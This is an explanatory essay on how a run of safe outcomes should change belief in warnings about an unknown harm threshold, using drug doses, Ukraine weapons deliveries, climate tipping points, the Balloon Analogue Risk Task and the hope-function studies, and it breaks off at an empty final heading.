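# Warnings about an unknown threshold: what repeated safe outcomes prove

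## What a threshold warning says

A threshold warning is a claim that harm begins above some uncertain level. The level may be the dose of a drug, the load on a beam, the amount of weapons one state sends to another state's enemy, or the computing power used for an AI system. People usually raise such levels in steps, and the early steps usually turn out fine. A timely warning will therefore be followed by a run of safe outcomes, meaning steps after which nobody has observed harm. Listeners then have to decide whether the run shows that the danger was imaginary, shows that it lies higher up, or proves very little either way.

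In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a patient who wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether the drug is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The doctor concedes that 100 mg was safe but advises against going higher. The patient takes 250 mg, then 500 mg, with no ill effect, and jeers that the doctor has been wrong in all three warnings and must be a fraud. Then the patient takes 1,000 mg and dies.

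Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" is not a failed prediction. Anyone who warns of a harm before it is certain will often warn several times before it happens. If listeners count each of those warnings as an error, they can use the same argument to dismiss every warning, including the correct ones.

Critics object that a doctor like this can never be proved wrong, because a death would confirm the warning and the doctor responds to each survival by naming a higher dose. Satya Benson, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, asked how high a dose the patient would have to take, and how many times, before the doctor should admit that the drug was harmless all along. Another reader compared warnings about highly capable AI to the Gospel verse about the day and hour that no man knows. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*,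 call a well-known case for AI catastrophe "functionally unfalsifiable", though as founders of an AI company they have a stake in the answer.

Benson's question is fair, and Alexander's lesson doesn't answer it. A warning can lose some support without having failed, and the complaint is about how much support it has lost. But the two sides are also largely talking about different statements.

### Four statements that listeners confuse

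The doctor said, "Don't do it, we don't know if it's safe", which is advice and a reason for it. But the patient heard a prediction that 100 mg would do harm. Disputes like this involve at least four different statements, and different observations bear on each.

One safe outcome refutes the warning "harm will come at this step", provided that enough time has passed for the harm to show. Careful warners seldom make such a definite claim, but people who make threats do. Alexander discusses commentators who noted that Vladimir Putin did not start a world war when the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS rocket launchers, ATACMS missiles or F-16 fighters, and who concluded that those who feared escalation had been wrong. A reader of Astral Codex Ten checked the posts Alexander had linked and objected that at least one made a different argument, that Putin had issued nuclear threats over each of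 these weapons and so his threats were bluffs. That inference seems reasonable, because a threat taken literally is a flat prediction, and a safe delivery counts against it. The same delivery is far weaker evidence against an analyst who never believed the threat and only thought escalation possible.

The analyst said "harm may come at this step", and no single outcome contradicts that. A speaker on the podcast episode *How to Forecast the Future* points out that one forecast can be conclusively wrong only if the forecaster gave 100% to something that did not happen or 0% to something that did. Alexander reads the warning about HIMARS as a claim of roughly a 2% chance of harm, and on that reading the safe outcome was the one the warner expected. Contradicting a "may" requires either direct evidence about the step itself, such as several thousand earlier patients who took 250 mg without harm,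 or a long series of warnings in which harm followed much less often than the warner's figures implied.

Outcomes can be used to judge a warner only if the warner gave figures. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, reports that people who see the words "could" or "might" in isolation take them to mean anything from about a 0.1 probability to about 0.85. His example is the columnist Thomas Friedman, who warned in the 1990s that expanding NATO eastward could trigger a nationalist backlash in Russia. Tetlock says such language makes it virtually impossible to assess a pundit's record. If a warner means 0.1 by each of three successive warnings, the chance of three safe outcomes is about 73%, but if the warner means 0.85, it is about 1 in 300. Three safe outcomes are therefore consistent with the first estimate and strong evidence against the second, even though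 the warnings could be worded identically.

"Harm will come at some level" has a different weakness, which is that no safe outcome can contradict it, because there is always a higher level to try. The philosopher of science Karl Popper noticed that claims of existence have the same problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates his point with unicorns, since failing to see one in one place does not establish that there are none elsewhere. Another philosopher, Grover Maxwell, gave the example that all solids have a melting point. A sample that stays solid at one temperature might still melt at a higher one. Popper did not think such claims were meaningless or useless, but he wanted them to come with a bound. No observation can contradict "all men are mortal", since a man of any age might die next year, but a man who reached 150 would contradict "all men die before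 the age of 150".

The same remedy works for the doctor's warning. "Some dose of this drug is toxic" is close to certain but nearly useless as advice, since Alexander himself says the same is true of water. "The toxic dose lies below 2,000 mg" could be proved wrong. A reply in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, apparently by Alexander, applies this reasoning to the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. If Castro had lived to 110, that would barely have been evidence that he was immortal, because mortal people have a small chance of living that long and immortality is so improbable to begin with. Living to 150 would have been much stronger evidence.

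Finally, "this step should be restricted or tested first" is a recommendation. It depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what drawbacks the precaution has. A householder who insures against fire for forty years and never has one has not made a mistake. Evidence would undermine the recommendation if it showed that the precaution's drawbacks outweigh the harm it averts, or that the proposed test could not have detected the harm. For example, several readers of Astral Codex Ten argued that withholding weapons from Ukraine might itself lead to something terrible if it let Russia win.

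Alexander concludes too quickly that since nobody except perhaps Putin knows where the line is, "it's always reasonable to be cautious". Not knowing where the line is supports "harm may come at this step", but "this step should be restricted" also requires an estimate of what the restriction would sacrifice. His argument is stronger when he asks only that people check for danger before a step, because a check usually sacrifices less than a ban. Following a recommendation also prevents people from gathering evidence about whether it was needed. If the patient had obeyed at 100 mg, nobody would have learned anything about that dose, and the doctor's critics would have had no safe outcome to cite.

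### Three kinds of risk

How much we can learn from a safe outcome also depends on the kind of danger. In the easiest case, a threshold must exist and only its location is uncertain. Alexander thinks several risks are like this: a drug has to become toxic at some dose, Castro had to die at some age, Putin has to respond at some level of provocation, and the chance of each rises with the dose, age or provocation. He also includes AI because he thinks it would be surprising if it never became powerful enough to be dangerous.

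With risks of this kind, a safe outcome shows that the levels already passed were safe, but it is much weaker evidence about those ahead. Alexander admits he forgot this in the case of Joe Biden. Critics had called Biden demented in 2020 and again in 2022, and each time he gave a good public performance. When they said it again in 2024, Alexander dismissed them as people who had already discredited themselves. But he estimates that a man of Biden's age has about a 4% chance of developing dementia in any year, so about 8% of risk had built up over the two years when he wasn't paying attention. He still thinks the political operation behind the charge was simply repeating it at every election, but Biden was ageing regardless of the operation's bad faith.

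Often it is unclear whether there is a threshold at all. One reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that some of Alexander's examples assume the point in dispute, and the complaint seems reasonable for his example about Putin. Alexander says that some escalation would obviously start a world war, and offers a nuclear attack on Moscow as proof. Such an attack would start one, but the dispute was about deliveries of conventional weapons, and there may be no threshold within that range. Another reader put 40% on the Russian missiles being too rusted to fly and a further 20% on nothing short of a nuclear strike on Moscow provoking a launch. Together, his estimates imply a 60% chance that no delivery of weapons, however large, would set off a nuclear war.

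Whether a threshold is certain to exist depends on the range of levels under discussion. Some quantity of the doctor's drug would almost certainly kill, but the range that a patient would plausibly swallow may or may not include a lethal dose. Within that range, a run of safe doses raises the likely position of the threshold, if there is one, and also makes it more likely that there is none.

The remaining kind of risk has no threshold. Alexander's example is a fictional character, Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans, if they win, will cancel elections and rule as dictators. They win, it does not happen, and she says it again at the next election. Alexander does not mean his argument to defend her, because the chance of a dictatorship does not climb from one election to the next until it reaches certainty. A listener should start with some fixed chance per term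 of office and keep it until new evidence arrives. If Penny claims special knowledge, the listener might raise that chance, but should lower it again as her confident predictions fail, at a rate that depends on how high a chance she gave. A reader of Astral Codex Ten put asteroid strikes in the same class, with a fixed chance per unit of time.

A threshold differs from a constant risk in what happens when somebody repeats a step without raising the level. Suppose the patient has taken 250 mg safely. If the only danger is crossing that patient's threshold, and doses do not build up in the body, a second 250 mg is safe too. If each dose carries an independent 2% chance of a fatal reaction, the second is as dangerous as the first. Alexander does not always keep the two apart. His calculations about Ukraine give every new weapon the same 2% chance of provoking a tactical nuclear strike, which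 is a constant risk like Penny's, although he lists provocation among the risks that rise. The 2% is a useful simplification for showing how little three safe deliveries prove, but it would be a poor guide to whether the fourth delivery is more dangerous than the third.

### The probability terms

A reader asked what Benson's switch would look like for the experimental drug, which has no standard table of risks. The reply on Astral Codex Ten was that the doctor should still be able to assign probabilities to the possible values of the drug's LD50, the dose that kills half of those who take it. This takes more work than looking up Castro's life expectancy. AI is harder still, according to the reply, because one must first choose whether to measure time, computing power or the amount of training data. Once the warner has chosen a quantity and assigned the probabilities, five terms are enough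 to describe how a safe outcome affects them.

A prior is the probability a person assigns to a claim before making an observation. If about 1% of buses get cancelled, a passenger who arrives at the stop just before ten has a prior of about 99% that the ten o'clock bus is on its way.

A posterior is the probability a person gives to something after seeing the evidence. Suppose somebody is 99% sure that an event will happen and thinks it equally likely to fall on any of the next 1,000 days. One quiet day hardly changes that probability. After 990 quiet days the posterior is down to about 50%, because the remaining ten days held only a hundredth of the event's original probability, which is about the same as the 1% chance that it would never happen.

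The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A delivery of weapons is certain to pass safely if escalation is impossible, and has a 98% chance of passing safely if each delivery carries a 2% risk of escalation. The ratio is 100 to 98, or about 1.02, so a safe delivery is barely evidence at all that escalation is impossible. Alexander calculates that someone who starts with even odds between the two hypotheses should still give the dangerous one a probability of 48.5% after three safe deliveries.

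The survival probability is the chance, under the warner's own prior, that every step up to a given level is safe. For the person with the 1,000 days, the chance of getting through the first 500 without the event is a little over 50%, and of getting through 990 about 2%. Safe outcomes are unsurprising while the survival probability is still high, but if they continue until it has fallen to 2%, the warner needs to explain why the event hasn't happened.

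The next-step risk is the probability that the next step causes harm, given that all the earlier ones were safe. It can rise while the overall danger falls, as a thought experiment from another reader of Astral Codex Ten shows. Somebody tosses a coin and hides a ball in one of 100 boxes if it lands tails. If it lands heads, all the boxes stay empty. Before anyone opens a box, there is a 50% chance that one of them holds a ball and a 0.5% chance that the first one does. After 99 empty boxes, only the last could hold a ball, and the chance that it does is about 1%. The next-step risk has roughly doubled, while the chance that there is a ball at all has fallen from 50% to about 1%.

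## What one safe outcome says about where the threshold lies

Suppose there is no coin toss, and somebody hides a ball in one of the 100 boxes. The chance that the first box holds it is 1 in 100. If that box is empty, the chance for the second is 1 in 99, and after 99 empty boxes the last one must hold the ball. The chance rises because each empty box leaves fewer places where the ball could be, even though nobody has moved it.

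A threshold warning works in the same way if a threshold certainly exists, it stays fixed, and crossing it causes harm immediately. Real cases often break one of these assumptions, since there may be no threshold, or harm at a given level may be partly random. But even the simple case shows why a warning can become stronger after a run of safe outcomes.

### The truncation formula

A safe outcome at level x rules out every threshold up to x. All the probability now falls on thresholds above x, in the same proportions as before. For example, a patient is certain to survive a 100 mg dose whether the threshold is 300 mg or 3,000 mg. The likelihood ratio between those two values is therefore 1, so the patient's survival gives no reason to favour either.

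Before the step, the probability that T lay between x and some higher level y was F(y) − F(x), and the probability that it lay anywhere above x was 1 − F(x). Dividing one by the other gives the posterior:

P(T ≤ y given T > x) = (F(y) − F(x)) / (1 − F(x))

If y is the next level somebody proposes to try, this is the next-step risk. Cutting off the lower part of a distribution and rescaling the rest is called truncation. Economists who model climate tipping points also use this rule. In *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, Liski and Salanié (2019) describe beliefs in such models as "simply truncated from below". They say the rule fits most real situations badly because harm often takes time to appear.

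For a repeated dose, y equals x, so the top of the fraction is zero and so is the risk. The doctor therefore learns nothing about 300 mg by repeating the 250 mg dose, however many times. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) builds this into its model of a planet with an unknown temperature threshold. In the model, the world risks crossing the threshold only when the temperature reaches a new high.

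Only the highest safe level matters. A patient who went straight to 500 mg and survived would leave the doctor with the same beliefs about the threshold as one who took 100 mg, 250 mg and then 500 mg. The second patient's three safe doses together show only that the threshold is above 500 mg, even if the patient jeers that the doctor has been wrong three times.

### The drug example in numbers

The strength of that evidence depends on the doctor's prior. Suppose the doctor is sure that the lethal dose for this patient is between 50 and 5,000 mg, but has little idea of its order of magnitude. The doctor could express this by spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling within the range is equally likely to contain the threshold. Then F(y) = ln(y/50) / ln(100).

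We can picture the patient's drug as one of 1,000 whose thresholds follow this prior. Each safe dose rules out the drugs that would have killed the patient at that dose.

| Dose | Drugs still possible before the dose | Drugs that would kill at this dose | Next-step risk | Median threshold if the dose is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 1,000 | 151 | 15% | 707 mg |
| 250 mg | 849 | 199 | 23% | 1,118 mg |
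| 500 mg | 650 | 150 | 23% | 1,581 mg |
| 1,000 mg | 500 | 151 | 30% | 2,236 mg |

The survival probability up to 500 mg is 50%, so three safe doses should surprise the doctor no more than a coin landing heads. Yet the warning at 1,000 mg is twice as strong as the warning at 100 mg, even though the patient has come to no harm in between. About the same number of drugs would kill at each dose, but only 500 drugs remain at 1,000 mg, compared with 1,000 at 100 mg.

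The patient is right that the drug looks safer than it did at the start, since the doctor's median estimate of the threshold has risen from 500 mg to 1,581 mg. But the next dose is more dangerous than the last, because it is much larger and the threshold must lie above the doses already taken safely.

The risk at each new dose depends heavily on the size of the step. The risk is about the same at 250 mg and at 500 mg only because the patient multiplied the dose by 2.5 the first time and by 2 the second. If the patient started at 100 mg and kept doubling the dose up to 1,600 mg, the risk would climb from 15% at the first dose to 18%, 22%, 27% and 38%. But if the patient added 100 mg at a time, the risk would be 18% from 100 to 200 mg, 8% from 500 to 600 mg, and 6% from 1,000 to 1,100 mg. A doctor with this prior should then make the later warnings weaker, at least until the dose approached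 2,000 mg, where the risk starts to rise again because of the upper limit.

### How the shape of the prior changes the response

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends starting with "some kind of rapidly rising graph" for such risks. F, the probability that the threshold lies at or below a given dose, can only rise with the dose. The next-step risk can rise, stay level or fall, depending on the prior and the steps.

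Under a uniform prior with an upper bound B, every value up to B is equally likely to be the threshold. The risk of crossing the threshold with a step of size d from a safe level x is d / (B − x), which grows as x approaches B. Lemoine and Traeger use this prior for global temperature, measured as warming since 1900, with an upper bound of 4.27°C in their main runs. Going from 1 to 2 degrees then carries a 31% risk of crossing the threshold. If each step proves safe, the risk rises to 44% for going from 2 to 3 degrees and 79% for going from 3 to 4 degrees.

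With an exponential prior, the risk of the next step depends only on its size, not on how far the level has already risen safely. The probability that the threshold lies above x is e^(−λx), where λ sets how quickly that probability falls as x increases, so a step of size d carries a risk of 1 − e^(−λd). The patient's risk still grows with each step because the steps get larger.

Under a power-law prior, the probability that the threshold lies above x is (m/x)^α, where m is the lowest possible threshold and α controls how fast the probability falls as x grows. Once a level x has proved safe, raising it by a fixed amount d carries less risk the larger x is, but doubling it always carries the same risk, 1 − 2^(−α). *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives a power law from the assumption that a technology's expected remaining lifetime is proportional to its present age. The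 equivalent assumption for a threshold warning would be that the further the level has already risen safely, the further it can be expected to keep rising safely.

The priors in the table below all have a median of 500 mg, so they all give the patient a 50% chance of surviving the first three doses.

| Prior | Risk of the first dose, 100 mg | Risk from 100 to 200 mg | Risk from 500 to 600 mg | Risk from 500 to 1,000 mg | New median after 500 mg is safe |
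|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1,000 mg | 10% | 11% | 20% | 100% | 750 mg |
| Exponential | 13% | 13% | 13% | 50% | 1,000 mg |
| Even on a log scale, 50 to 5,000 mg | 15% | 18% | 8% | 30% | 1,581 mg |
| Power law from 50 mg | 19% | 19% | 5% | 19% | 5,000 mg |

After the same three safe doses, a doctor with the uniform prior is certain that 1,000 mg will kill, while a doctor with the power-law prior is no more worried than before the first dose. Both were equally unsurprised by the safe doses. The prior that looks least alarming at 100 mg is also the most alarming at 1,000 mg. The safe doses alone therefore don't show whether the doctor should be more or less worried by now.

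### Choosing a shape when data are scarce

People who face an unknown threshold rarely have records of earlier crossings from which to estimate a prior, so they must choose its shape largely by judgement. This choice can affect even experts' recommendations. Liski and Salanié compare Lemoine and Traeger's work with a study by Lontzek and colleagues, in which the hazard rate, the risk per unit of a very small step, never exceeds a fixed ceiling. Under a bounded prior, the hazard rate grows without limit near the bound. Liski and Salanié describe the two studies' implications for climate policy as almost orthogonal, but caution that the models also differ in other ways.

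Researchers often choose a prior partly for convenience, which is a poor reason for a choice with such consequences. Guillouet and Martimort (2026) study a threshold that people may cross without noticing, and point out in *Acting in the Darkness* that an exponential prior makes their equations much easier to solve. Liski and Salanié assume that the hazard rate never falls as the level rises, which rules out the power law.

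An upper bound needs particular care because the prior makes harm nearly certain just below it. Raising the doctor's upper limit from 5,000 to 50,000 mg, with the log-scale prior otherwise unchanged, lowers the risk at 1,000 mg from 30% to 15%. No patient data justify either figure. Lemoine and Traeger set their bound so that the average threshold would be 2.5°C, which they considered consistent with the political limit of 2°C, and then tried bounds from 3 to 9°C. Raising the bound to 9°C lowers the risk of going from 3 to 4°C from 79% to 17%. Reporting such a range seems much better than reporting one figure that depends mainly on a guess about the bound.

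A warner's knowledge of the subject can narrow the choice of prior. If the uncertainty is about the order of magnitude, a prior spread evenly on a logarithmic scale makes more sense than one spread evenly in milligrams, which would put 90% of the probability between 500 and 5,000 mg simply because most of the range lies there. If the middle of the range seems more likely than the ends, the doctor could use a lognormal prior, which is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), a study of how long stored facts stay current, notes that the lognormal hazard rate rises to a peak and then declines. So the risk of each extra milligram eventually falls, although the risk of each doubling keeps rising.

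Doublings are easier to reason about than equal additions because the risk of the next doubling rises under the uniform, exponential, log-scale and lognormal priors, and stays constant under the power law. A warner who is sure that one of these priors is right, but can't say which, at least knows that each new doubling of a patient's dose is no less risky than the last.

That no longer holds if the warner mixes several priors and lets the safe outcomes change their weights. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) gives the hazard rate of such a mixture as an average of the components' hazard rates, weighted by how likely each component made survival up to that point. Suppose the doctor gives equal weight to the four priors in the table. All four made survival to 500 mg equally likely, so their weights are still equal at that dose, and the risk at 1,000 mg is the plain average, about 50%. If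 the patient survives that as well, the result rules out the uniform prior and gives the power law more weight. The risk of doubling again to 2,000 mg is then about 41%. That risk would have risen or stayed the same under each surviving prior alone, but the safe dose shifted weight towards the priors that gave a lower risk of harm.

Guillouet and Martimort show that, under mild conditions, a prior with a higher hazard rate at every level calls for more restraint at the beginning. The four priors for the drug cannot be ranked this way, because their order reverses between the first dose and the fourth, so none of them is the most cautious throughout. It is better to ask the doctor, before the first dose, how dangerous 1,000 mg would be if 500 mg turned out to be safe. Answers of 100%, 50%, 30% and 19% would distinguish four doctors who all give 500 mg as their median.

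### The Balloon Analogue Risk Task

Most people who raise a level step by step never write down a prior. Psychologists have tried to infer one from behaviour with the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, which Carl Lejuez and colleagues introduced in 2002. A player presses a button to inflate a balloon on a screen, earning a few cents with each pump. The player can stop and keep that balloon's money, but loses it if the balloon bursts first. A session normally has 30 balloons.

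For each balloon, the computer picks a bursting point at random from 1 to 128, so the hidden threshold has a bounded uniform prior and the truncation formula gives the risk. *Evaluating Cognitive Sequential Risk-Taking Models* (Pleskac, 2004) gives the chance of a burst on pump i, after i − 1 safe pumps, as 1 / (128 − i + 1). This chance is 0.8% on the first pump, 1.5% on the 64th and 3.4% on the 100th, and the 128th pump always bursts the balloon. A player who plans to make i pumps keeps the money with probability (128 − i)/128, so average winnings are highest at 64 pumps.

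*Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults* wrongly describes the risk of a burst on each pump as rising linearly from 1/128 to 1. A linear rise would put the risk at about 50% by the 64th pump, and nearly every balloon would burst long before then. The same paper reports that younger adults typically pump about half the optimal number of times.

In the version of the balloon task used for *DAT1 Polymorphism Is Associated with Risk Taking*, players were told that each balloon would burst somewhere between the first pump and the point at which it filled the screen, but not how the chance of bursting changed from pump to pump. A player might reasonably guess that every pump carries the same risk.

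Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez (2005), in *Modeling behavior in a clinically diagnostic sequential risk-taking task*, concluded that players assume every pump carries the same risk. According to Pleskac's account, they fitted models to the choices of 58 people. In the four most successful models, players believed the risk was either constant or rising, and decided how far to go either before each balloon or before each pump. All four fitted better than a model in which players moved a target number of pumps up or down after each balloon, and the two constant-risk models fitted best. The researchers chose between those two by checking which model's parameters correlated with the risky behaviour that players reported in their own lives. This favoured the model in which players decide before each balloon.

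In the winning model, players learn from experience but wrongly assume that every pump on a balloon carries the same risk. Suppose a player starts with a belief equivalent to seeing 49 safe pumps out of 50, a risk of 2% per pump. After 30 safe pumps on one balloon, the player expects a risk of 1 in 80, or 1.25%, on every pump of the next balloon. The player treats the safe pumps as evidence that pumping is safer in general, although each one made the next pump on that balloon slightly more dangerous.

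The mistake is small over the range in which most people play. The true risk rises only from 0.8% on the first pump to 1.0% on the 32nd, so a player who stops around there would hardly notice the difference, and a researcher would have trouble telling which belief the player held. Pleskac also suggested that the constant-risk models may fit better merely because they are more flexible.

To find out, he replaced the balloon with a pond containing one blue fish and many red ones. Players earned 5 cents for each red fish and lost all the money from that trip if they caught the blue one. In one condition they kept the red fish they caught, so the risk rose with every cast. In the other they threw the red fish back, so the risk stayed constant. Players knew which rule applied, and 71 people completed 30 trips under each rule, once with the number of fish visible and once with it hidden.

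Pleskac compared the two models in which players plan ahead. When the number was hidden and the risk rose, the correct rising-risk model fitted 46 players better and the constant-risk model 24. When the risk was constant, the constant-risk model fitted 44 players better and the rising-risk model 24. This suggests that many people recognise a rising risk once somebody explains how it works. But the result depends on leaving out the models in which players decide before each cast. With those included, and with a penalty for extra parameters, a rising-risk model fitted 34 players best and a constant-risk model 37. Pleskac's simulations also showed that he could not reliably identify the model that generated the data with either of his measures of fit.

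Later modelling has challenged other parts of the 2005 account. In *The Scaled Target Learning Model*, Zhou, Myung and Pitt describe players as adjusting their pumping strategy after wins and losses, an idea similar to the one Wallsten and colleagues had rejected. They report that their model matches or beats three competitors. *Exploring dual-process models of the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* (Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on three experiments, got the best results from a model in which two mental systems are active at once and players evaluate their options by frequencies. *Mathematical Modeling of Risk-Taking in Bipolar Disorder* questions whether players fix a target before they start pumping. In its preferred model, they weigh the possible loss as they go.

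None of these directly tests whether players think the risk is constant, and some later work assumes they do. *A Joint Modelling Approach to Analyze Risky Decisions*, for example, gives each player a single subjective burst probability per balloon, so a good fit from its model would be weak evidence that players ignore the rising risk.

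## When safe outcomes count against the danger itself

The balloon in the psychologists' task always bursts by the 128th pump, but the experimental drug may have no lethal dose between 50 and 5,000 mg. In that case, the patient could take every dose in the range and live. If the doctor allows for this possibility, each safe dose also lowers the chance that there is a lethal dose in that range.

### Adding harmless drugs to the pool

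Suppose we add 250 drugs with no threshold anywhere in the range to the 1,000 drugs whose thresholds follow the doctor's log-scale prior. The patient's drug is equally likely to be any of the 1,250, so the doctor starts out 80% sure it is dangerous. At 100 mg, 151 of the dangerous drugs would kill the patient and none of the harmless ones would. If the patient lives, 849 dangerous and 250 harmless drugs remain, and the doctor's confidence that the drug is dangerous falls to 849/1,099, or 77%.

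To write this as a formula, let q be the prior probability that a threshold exists in the range, and let S(x) be the survival probability up to level x, worked out on the assumption that it does exist. Then:

P(danger given safety up to x) = qS(x) / (qS(x) + 1 − q)

Survival is certain if the drug is harmless and has probability S(x) if it is dangerous, so S(x) is the likelihood ratio of danger to harmlessness. Multiplying the starting odds on danger by S(x) gives the updated odds. The doctor starts at 4 to 1, and the survival probability up to 500 mg is one half, so after three safe doses the odds are 2 to 1, a 67% probability of danger.

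The next-step risk is the figure from the truncation formula multiplied by the doctor's current belief that there is a threshold at all.

| Dose | Dangerous drugs left before the dose | Harmless drugs left | Belief in the danger | Next-step risk | Next-step risk if a threshold were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 1,000 | 250 | 80% | 12% | 15% |
| 250 mg | 849 | 250 | 77% | 18% | 23% |
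| 500 mg | 650 | 250 | 72% | 17% | 23% |
| 1,000 mg | 500 | 250 | 67% | 20% | 30% |

Belief in the danger can only fall while the patient survives, because safe doses remove dangerous drugs from the pool and never harmless ones. The risk at the next step depends on how many drugs would kill at that dose and how many are left in the pool. The number that would kill is 151 at both 100 mg and 1,000 mg, but the pool shrinks from 1,250 to 750 between those doses, so the risk is higher at 1,000 mg. The risk dips slightly at 500 mg because of the size of the step. The number of drugs that would kill drops by a quarter, from 199 to 150, while the pool shrinks by less than a fifth.

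Three safe doses lower the risk of death from 1,000 mg to 20%. A patient who began with that dose would have faced a 52% risk, since 651 of the 1,250 drugs kill at or below it.

With other priors, the doctor should warn less strongly as the doses go up. Under the exponential prior with the same median, a doctor who was initially 80% sure of the danger would put the risk at 10% for the first 100 mg and at 9% for the step from 500 to 600 mg. The risk falls only because the safe doses have made the doctor less sure that the danger exists.

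### The hope function

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked through the same arithmetic with a lost letter. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and leaves them somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. Somebody searches the drawers one by one. After i empty drawers:

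P(letter is in the desk) = 0.8(8 − i) / (8 − 0.8i)

P(letter is in the next drawer) = 0.8 / (8 − 0.8i)

Falk and colleagues call these the long-term and short-term hope functions. After one empty drawer, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% to 78%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 11%. After four empty drawers, the chances are 67% and 17%. After seven, both are 33%, because only one drawer is left to open. The two chances move in opposite directions, as they did for the ball that a coin toss might have left in one of 100 boxes.

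The same holds when people dread what they are looking for. Falk and colleagues imagine police searching a neighbourhood house by house for an escaped prisoner, after a tip from a usually reliable source. The officers are right to be more alert at each new door, even though the prisoner is less and less likely to be in the neighbourhood at all.

Their other example comes from a novel by Graham Greene. The rich Dr Fischer invites six guests to pull crackers from a barrel. He tells them that five crackers contain cheques for two million Swiss francs and the sixth contains a bomb. Suppose the guests think the bomb is as likely to be a hoax as real. The first guest then faces a risk of 1/12. If nothing explodes, the risk rises to 1/11 for the second guest, 1/10 for the third, and eventually 1/7 for the last. By the last guest's turn, the chance that there is a bomb at all has fallen from 1/2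 to 1/7.

Before anyone has pulled a cracker, all six places in the queue are equally dangerous, although one guest, Mrs Montgomery, pushes to the front because she thinks the odds will never be as good again. The last guest faces the 1/7 risk only if the first five crackers are harmless. The probability of that is 7/12, so the last guest's risk at the outset is 7/12 times 1/7, or 1/12.

A warner's figures can change in the same way without the warner having a change of mind. Before the first dose, the doctor would have given a 12% chance that the patient would work up to 1,000 mg and die of that dose. After three safe doses, the doctor gives a 20% chance. Both figures follow from the same prior, and the doctor could have announced both before the first dose, so a critic would be wrong to accuse the doctor of raising the alarm just as the evidence was turning reassuring.

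The short-term chance rises only if each failure rules out a place for good. Falk and colleagues also consider a drunk man who tries keys in the dark without setting the failed ones aside, because he forgets to. Each failure lowers both of his chances. If the person at the desk were equally forgetful, seven failed tries would lower the chance that the letter was in the desk to 61%, and the chance of finding it on the next try from 10% to about 8%.

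The calculation about Ukraine on Astral Codex Ten assumes a constant 2% risk per delivery, however many safe deliveries came before. Starting from even odds that this risk exists at all, the estimated risk of the first delivery is 1%, and after three safe ones the estimate for the fourth is 0.97%. Each safe delivery very slightly lowers the estimated risk of the next, the opposite of what happens in Alexander's drug example.

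### How well people judge the two chances

Falk and colleagues tested whether people can see this for themselves. They recruited 61 students in Massachusetts, 36 studying psychology at university and 25 in their last year of high school. Each student answered one question about the desk and one about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. One question was about the long-term chance and the other was about the short-term chance. One asked for three numbers, and the other asked only whether the chance had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

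Thirty-five students, more than half, gave answers in which the long-term chance fell, and 27 gave answers in which the short-term chance rose. Only 12 got both directions right, and nobody gave a correct set of three numbers. In a pilot study with 42 law students in Jerusalem, the share who got both directions right was also about a fifth.

In two thirds of the answers, students assumed that one of the chances stays fixed. Some fixed the long-term chance. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others fixed the chance for each drawer at 10% and subtracted ten points from the desk's chance every time a drawer turned out empty. This gives 40% after four empty drawers and 10% after seven, but the right answers are 67% and 33%.

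Both mistakes are easy to make about warnings. A doctor who treats the long-term chance as fixed will stay 80% sure of the danger after any number of safe doses. A patient who subtracts the ruled-out cases from the dangerous ones but not from the total will think the chance of danger has fallen to 500/1,250, or 40%, after 500 mg, when it should be 500/750, or 67%.

The reader who gave a 60% chance that no delivery of weapons would set off a nuclear war made this second mistake when arguing with Alexander about Ukraine. The reader put 20% on Putin carrying out his threats and spread the last 20% evenly over 200 provocations, at 0.1% each. After 136 threats had come to nothing, the reader still put the risk of the next provocation at 0.1%, and of the remaining 64 together at 6.4%. But by then events had ruled out possibilities that held about a third of the original probability, so the figures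 should have been about 0.15% and 9.6%.

Falk and colleagues suspect that many students saw the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it describes what the searcher knows. They also blame introductory statistics courses. All the students had learned that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, and some wrongly applied this to drawers.

Another student solved both problems by imagining that the letter was in one of ten places, eight drawers and two places elsewhere. Each drawer found empty eliminates one place, but the two places elsewhere remain. The researchers turned this into a picture of a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. With the picture, 18 of 54 students got all three numbers right. In a larger survey of 109 students at the Hebrew University, 44% were right about the unlocked drawers as a whole and 67% about the next drawer.

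The same 163 students then tried the bus problem, and none solved it. In the larger survey, 68 students had just solved the matching desk problem. Falk and colleagues think the trick failed to transfer because the locked drawers gave the missing 20% a visible place. In the bus problem, the missing 40% stands for routes that have closed for the night, which can't be added to the wait as extra time.

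The participants were students answering written questions about letters and buses. Falk and colleagues point out that people might judge differently if they were waiting for symptoms of cancer to return. But the basic difficulty seems robust. Teigen and Keren (2007), in *Waiting for the bus*, tested 16 versions of a problem in which a bus leaves early 10% of the time and comes more than ten minutes late another 10%. A passenger who arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing the bus has a 50% chance of catching it, because only those two equally likely possibilities remain. Most people answered 10% or 90%. To be understood, someone giving a warning should probably show the harmless cases explicitly, as in the example of the 250 harmless drugs, and do so again for each new subject.

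### When a believer should switch

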